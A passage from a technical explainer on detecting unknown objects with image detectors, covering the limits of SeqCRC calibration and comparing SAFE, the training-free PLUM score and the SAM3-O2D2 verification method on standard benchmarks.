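A user can therefore have tight boxes or short lists of classes, but not both. With the mixed rule, a typical box is 40% longer on each side and has almost nine possible classes. Relaxing the combined limit to 20% reduced the enlargement to 4% and the lists to 0.9 classes on average, so some boxes had no class.

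There are also too many boxes. An average COCO image has about seven labelled objects, so most of the 26 boxes are duplicates or false. SeqCRC doesn't limit false boxes, because its proof requires losses that never rise as λ grows, and precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops. Andéol and colleagues tried replacing precision with an upper bound that meets this requirement, but the bound was generally too loose to be useful.

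The box and class losses can violate the same requirement, because adding a box may change which box an object is paired with. An upper bound works for these losses, but it makes the boxes and sets larger.

The guarantee is also weaker than finding 95% of objects. Step 1 counts boxes without checking where they are, so an image with three pedestrians and three boxes on empty road passes that step. In the next two steps, several objects may share a box. If the detector misses a pedestrian next to a car, an enlarged "car" box can cover both, and the pedestrian counts as correctly classified if "person" is in that box's set.

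The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each kind of image. If 5% of images are taken at night, an average loss of 5% could mean 60% at night and 2.1% by day. The guarantee assumes that the labelled calibration images and the new images are drawn independently from the same conditions, so it can fail in fog if the calibration images contain none. The user can then recalibrate on foggy images. Calibration images don't have to resemble the original training data, so a user who has never seen that data can still apply SeqCRC. Inconsistent labels are harder to deal with, because matching them may require very large boxes.

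SeqCRC's guarantee doesn't cover unknown objects. SeqCRC can build its sets only from the known classes, so a fox might get the set "dog, cat". A user of an online service should also check whether the service returns low-scoring boxes and the probabilities of all classes. Andéol and colleagues discarded only boxes with scores below 0.001. If a service hides every box below 0.5, SeqCRC can't lower the threshold past that point, and if the service returns only one label per box, SeqCRC has no probabilities to build a set from.

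### With internal features: a small network beside the detector

Access to the detector's features allows better scores for detecting unknown objects. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) keeps the detector frozen and trains a small separate network on features from its backbone.

The chosen layers combine residual connections with batch normalisation. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which tends to preserve differences between images. Batch normalisation subtracts the average activation recorded during training and divides by the recorded standard deviation. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, an ordinary activation of 3 becomes 1, while an activation of 8 from an unfamiliar object becomes 6. ResNet-50, a common backbone, has four such layers.

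SAFE collects the features inside each predicted box from all four layers and joins them into one long vector. The small network learns to tell vectors of ordinary known objects from vectors of the same objects after an adversarial change to the image. This change adds a small amount to each pixel, or subtracts it, in whichever direction raises the detector's loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

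The network has three layers and trains for five passes. The user doesn't need unknown objects, but does need the known training images and enough access to the detector to compute gradients. Wilson and colleagues report that SAFE lowered FPR95 on OpenImages to 17.7%, from the best earlier result of 48.3%.

An altered image of a dog still shows a dog, so it isn't obvious what the small network learns from this task. Lee, Park and Kang found in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) that much of SAFE's success came from the images rather than the objects. In the standard tests, known and unknown objects come from different photograph collections, so a method can score well by detecting which collection an image came from.

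Lee and colleagues checked this with boxes that contain no object. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50% when it compares such background boxes from the two collections, but SAFE's AUROC differed from 50% by 21 to 44 points. They also replaced the known objects from PASCAL VOC with objects of the same classes from COCO, so that known and unknown objects came from the same collection. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28 points, which would leave it close to chance, since it was 78.6% in the standard test. Users of SAFE should therefore test it on known and unknown objects photographed with the same camera.

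### Ranking a box among similar known boxes

Lee and colleagues propose PLUM, a score that requires no training. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it measures how far a box's features lie from the known classes, but it differs from earlier versions in the features it uses and in what it compares the distance with.

1. PLUM takes the output of the last backbone stage inside the box, averages it over a grid of 7 by 7 cells and rescales the result to length 1. For ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 numbers.
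2. It runs the detector on images of known objects and computes an average feature vector for each predicted class and one covariance matrix for all classes. This requires no labels.
3. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from a new box to the nearest class average.
4. It ranks this distance among those of reference boxes of similar size that likewise touch, or don't touch, the border of the image.

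The last step is necessary because size and position affect the distance even for known objects. In an example from Lee and colleagues, small known boxes have distances around 10, large ones have distances around 0, and unknown objects are always 2 farther out than known ones of the same size. A single threshold that keeps 95% of known boxes rejects 10% of the small known boxes and misses every large unknown object. The AUROC is 71% when all boxes are ranked together and 92% when each size is ranked separately.

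PLUM sorts boxes into four size levels, with limits at 112, 224 and 448 pixels for the square root of the area. Combined with border contact, this gives eight groups. Within each group, PLUM also fits a straight line to remove the remaining effect of size. If r of the n reference boxes in a group are at least as distant as the new box, its rank is

p = (1 + r) / (n + 1)

Suppose the detector labels a fox "dog", and the box is 150 by 150 pixels and away from the border. PLUM compares it with 99 known boxes of that kind. If two of them are at least as distant, p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. A user who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would mark the box "unknown", but one who accepts only 1% would keep the label "dog".

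Suppose a new box contains a known object and its distance is exchangeable with those of the 99 reference boxes, meaning any order of the 100 distances is equally likely. The chance that it is among the three most distant is then 3%, which is the rate of false alarms. This holds for any score and any distribution of distances.

A user needs enough reference boxes for p to reach the chosen rejection level, because with n boxes, p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). One of the BDD100K groups had only 68 reference boxes, so PLUM could never reject a box in it at the 1% level.

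The rate applies to each box, not each image. If an image has six known boxes and their errors are independent, a 5% level flags at least one of them in 26% of images. Lee and colleagues leave controlling errors over a whole image to future work.

### How well PLUM works

With Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC, PLUM's AUROC was 91.5% for unknown objects from COCO and 94.5% for those from OpenImages, compared with 89.6% and 85.7% for VOS, which requires retraining. With BDD100K as the training set, PLUM reached 95.1% and 97.5%, and VOS reached 86.5% and 88.7%. Many unknown objects were still accepted as known, since PLUM's FPR95 on PASCAL VOC was 44.2% for objects from COCO and 29.3% for those from OpenImages.

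On PASCAL VOC, much of this came from the ranking. With the same features but a single ranking for all boxes, AUROC averaged 74.2% over the two sets of unknown objects, compared with 93.0% for PLUM. PLUM's false alarms were also more even across groups. At a nominal level of 5%, it rejected between 0.8% and 7.5% of known boxes, depending on the group, compared with 0.05% to 20.1% for the single ranking.

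Ignoring border contact in the ranking can also improve a detector's results. For Deformable DETR trained on BDD100K, about a third of the boxes on unknown objects touched the border, compared with 2.7% of those on known objects. Boxes at the border have larger distances whether or not the object is unknown, so a single ranking got some unknown objects right only because of their position. PLUM removes this advantage, and average AUROC fell from 95.8% to 94.4%. The loss is acceptable if some unknown objects will appear away from the edge of the picture, such as a fox in the middle of the road.

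The choice of layer mattered as much as the ranking. Lee and colleagues applied the full PLUM procedure to features from different parts of the detectors trained on PASCAL VOC:

| Features | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, last backbone stage | 93.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, feature pyramid (combines backbone stages) | 82.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, last layer before the logits | 65.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, logits | 76.9 |
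| Deformable DETR, last backbone stage | 92.9 |
| Deformable DETR, decoder | 48.8 |

Their explanation is that the later layers are trained only to find and classify known objects, so they need not preserve other differences. This fits the earlier argument about compression and suggests that methods such as VOS and SIREN work on features that have already lost much of the evidence that an object is unknown. However, a low AUROC doesn't prove that the evidence is gone. If foxes and dogs differ along only a few of many feature directions, variation along the rest can mask that difference in a distance computed over all of them.

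PLUM passed most of the checks that SAFE failed. When both known and unknown objects came from COCO, its AUROC changed by only 0.6 points. On background boxes, its AUROC was within 6 points of 50% in three of the four tests but reached 73.5% for PASCAL VOC against OpenImages. The 94.5% for that pair therefore partly reflects differences between the two datasets' photographs, and the 91.5% for COCO is more trustworthy. Both figures come from the standard test sets, which count some known objects as unknown.

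### What PLUM needs, and where it fails

A user needs access to the backbone and several thousand boxes around known objects. Lee and colleagues used all 16,551 training images for PASCAL VOC and 10,000 for BDD100K. Since PLUM doesn't use labels, someone without the training data could use their own images, as long as these contain few unknown objects. For example, if ten of the 99 reference boxes are unnoticed foxes, a new fox that is more distant than all 89 known objects and five of the ten foxes gets p = (1 + 5) / 100 = 0.06, so a test at the 5% level no longer flags it as unknown.

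Taking reference boxes from the training images carries a different risk, because the detector has learned from these images and may give known objects in them smaller distances than known objects in new images. Lee and colleagues showed that the rate of false alarms then exceeds the chosen level by at most δ. For any cutoff distance, the share of boxes beyond it may be larger among new known boxes than among reference boxes, and δ is the largest such difference across all cutoffs. On validation images, δ was at most 5.2 percentage points for PLUM and as high as 49 for a single ranking.

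These validation images came from the same datasets as the training images. Fog could make δ much larger. If it moved 30% of known cars beyond the distance that only 5% of the reference boxes exceed, PLUM would mark those cars "unknown". New reference boxes from foggy images would bring the rate back to 5%, but foxes might then be harder to find, because they would have to stand out from cars and dogs that are also in fog.

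PLUM also cannot recover information that the backbone doesn't contain. In one published example, it accepted a zebra that resembled a horse. It was also weaker on very small boxes. With COCO as the unknown data, AUROC was 84.8% for the smallest PASCAL VOC boxes away from the border, compared with 94.2% for boxes two size levels larger.

### With a second model

A user who can't inspect the detector may be able to run another model on the same image. Görnhardt and colleagues used SAM3, a large model from Meta that finds the objects matching a class name given as text. Their method, SAM3-O2D2, needs only the detector's boxes and labels, so it would also work with a detector run as an online service.

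If the detector outputs a "car" and a "dog", the method prompts SAM3 to find cars and then dogs. A detector's box counts as known if SAM3 returns a high enough scoring box for the same class that overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.2. If the "dog" is really a fox, SAM3 should find no dog there, and the method marks the box "unknown".

The table compares this method with the others on Deformable DETR. The figures are percentages, and each pair gives the result for unknown objects from COCO first and from OpenImages second. Only SIREN changes the detector's weights.

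| Method | AUROC, PASCAL VOC | FPR95, PASCAL VOC | AUROC, BDD100K | FPR95, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN, nearest neighbour | 79.0 / 75.4 | 64.0 / 67.7 | 86.1 / 89.2 | 54.8 / 48.2 |
| SAFE | 77.3 / 97.5 | 50.4 / 7.3 | 85.6 / 94.3 | 39.4 / 21.8 |
| PLUM | 90.7 / 95.1 | 43.2 / 25.6 | 93.0 / 95.8 | 37.3 / 19.3 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 97.5 / 94.6 | 6.6 / 16.5 | 98.5 / 98.4 | 4.6 / 5.0 |

The figures for SAM3-O2D2 come from smaller samples, the first 400 images of each collection (200 for BDD100K). Results on the full BDD100K test were almost the same. The margin over PLUM is large except for PASCAL VOC against OpenImages, where some of the results counted as errors were correct. In one case, SAM3 confirmed a bottle that was plainly visible in an image that should have contained no known object.

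These tests are easier because they never mix known and unknown objects in one image. With no known object present, matching boxes loosely can do little harm, and Görnhardt and colleagues got their best results without an overlap requirement. They also ran a harder test on COCO's full validation set, where known and unknown objects, such as a dog and a fox, could appear together. AUROC was 94.1% and FPR95 was 16.2% with the overlap requirement, and FPR95 rose to 20.6% without it. An earlier method, RONIN, which redraws each object with an image generator and compares the result with the original, had an FPR95 of 51.2%.

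The method adds about 0.1 seconds per image to the detector's own time on an A100, a data-centre processor. SAM3 takes 63 milliseconds to process the image, then 36 for one class or 53 for three. A camera that records 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so the method is too slow to check every frame on an A100, and it is slower still on the weaker hardware in a car. It could check every fourth frame, or run only when a decision depends on a particular box. Limiting the classes to three hardly reduces the time, because processing the image takes more than half of it.

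The method also depends on which classes SAM3 can recognise. A fox is unknown to the detector, but SAM3 can probably recognise it because it was trained on far more images. The test objects from COCO and OpenImages are also mostly everyday things, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works on X-ray scans or machine parts. If SAM3 doesn't recognise the name of a part that the detector was trained to find, the method will mark correct boxes "unknown". A user should first check on a set of labelled images how many correct boxes SAM3 confirms. The same images can be used to set its score threshold, and the method needs no other labelled data.

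SAM3 can make the same mistake as the detector. When the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant", SAM3 also found a potted plant there. SAM3 can also fail to confirm a label, as it did for a "chair" that looked more like an armchair. AUROC was lower for small objects (90.8%) than for large ones (98.3%), and slightly lower in poor light. The method has no reference sample that could go out of date, but fog might still prevent SAM3 from confirming real cars.

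When the threshold was set to reject 5% of the boxes on PASCAL VOC images, few of the rejected boxes were real known objects. Known objects that SAM3 had failed to confirm made up only 0.27% of all boxes, and detector mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box around nothing, made up the other 4.73%. Rejecting these mistakes helps a user who wants to remove every kind of wrong box. But a rejected box does not necessarily contain an unknown object, so driving software that treats each one as an obstacle would sometimes brake when the road is empty.

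### Unknown objects without a box

SAFE, PLUM and SAM3-O2D2 all start from the detector's boxes, so they can't flag an object that the detector missed. Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL VOC produced no box for 27% of the OpenImages photographs and 36% of the COCO photographs in the standard tests. VOS reduced these shares only to 24% and 33%, so retraining with it would have helped little. For Deformable DETR, Görnhardt and colleagues count images without a box as reducing computation, because SAM3 doesn't have to run on them. These images made up between 37% and 76% of the test images, depending on the detector and the collection.

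If the detector gave the fox a low-scoring box, lowering the confidence threshold can recover that box. PLUM or SAM3-O2D2 can then check the additional boxes, although PLUM needs reference boxes collected at the same low threshold. More boxes also mean more false alarms and, for SAM3, often more classes to search for.

If the detector produces no box for an object at any threshold, the box has to come from another source. A user could run a class-free detector, like the one Isaac-Medina and colleagues used, alongside the original detector without changing either. Someone who already runs SAM3 could instead prompt it with "animal" or "obstacle" in every image, rather than only with the classes the detector reported. Görnhardt and colleagues did not test this, and SAM3 would have to run on every image, including those where their method skips it.
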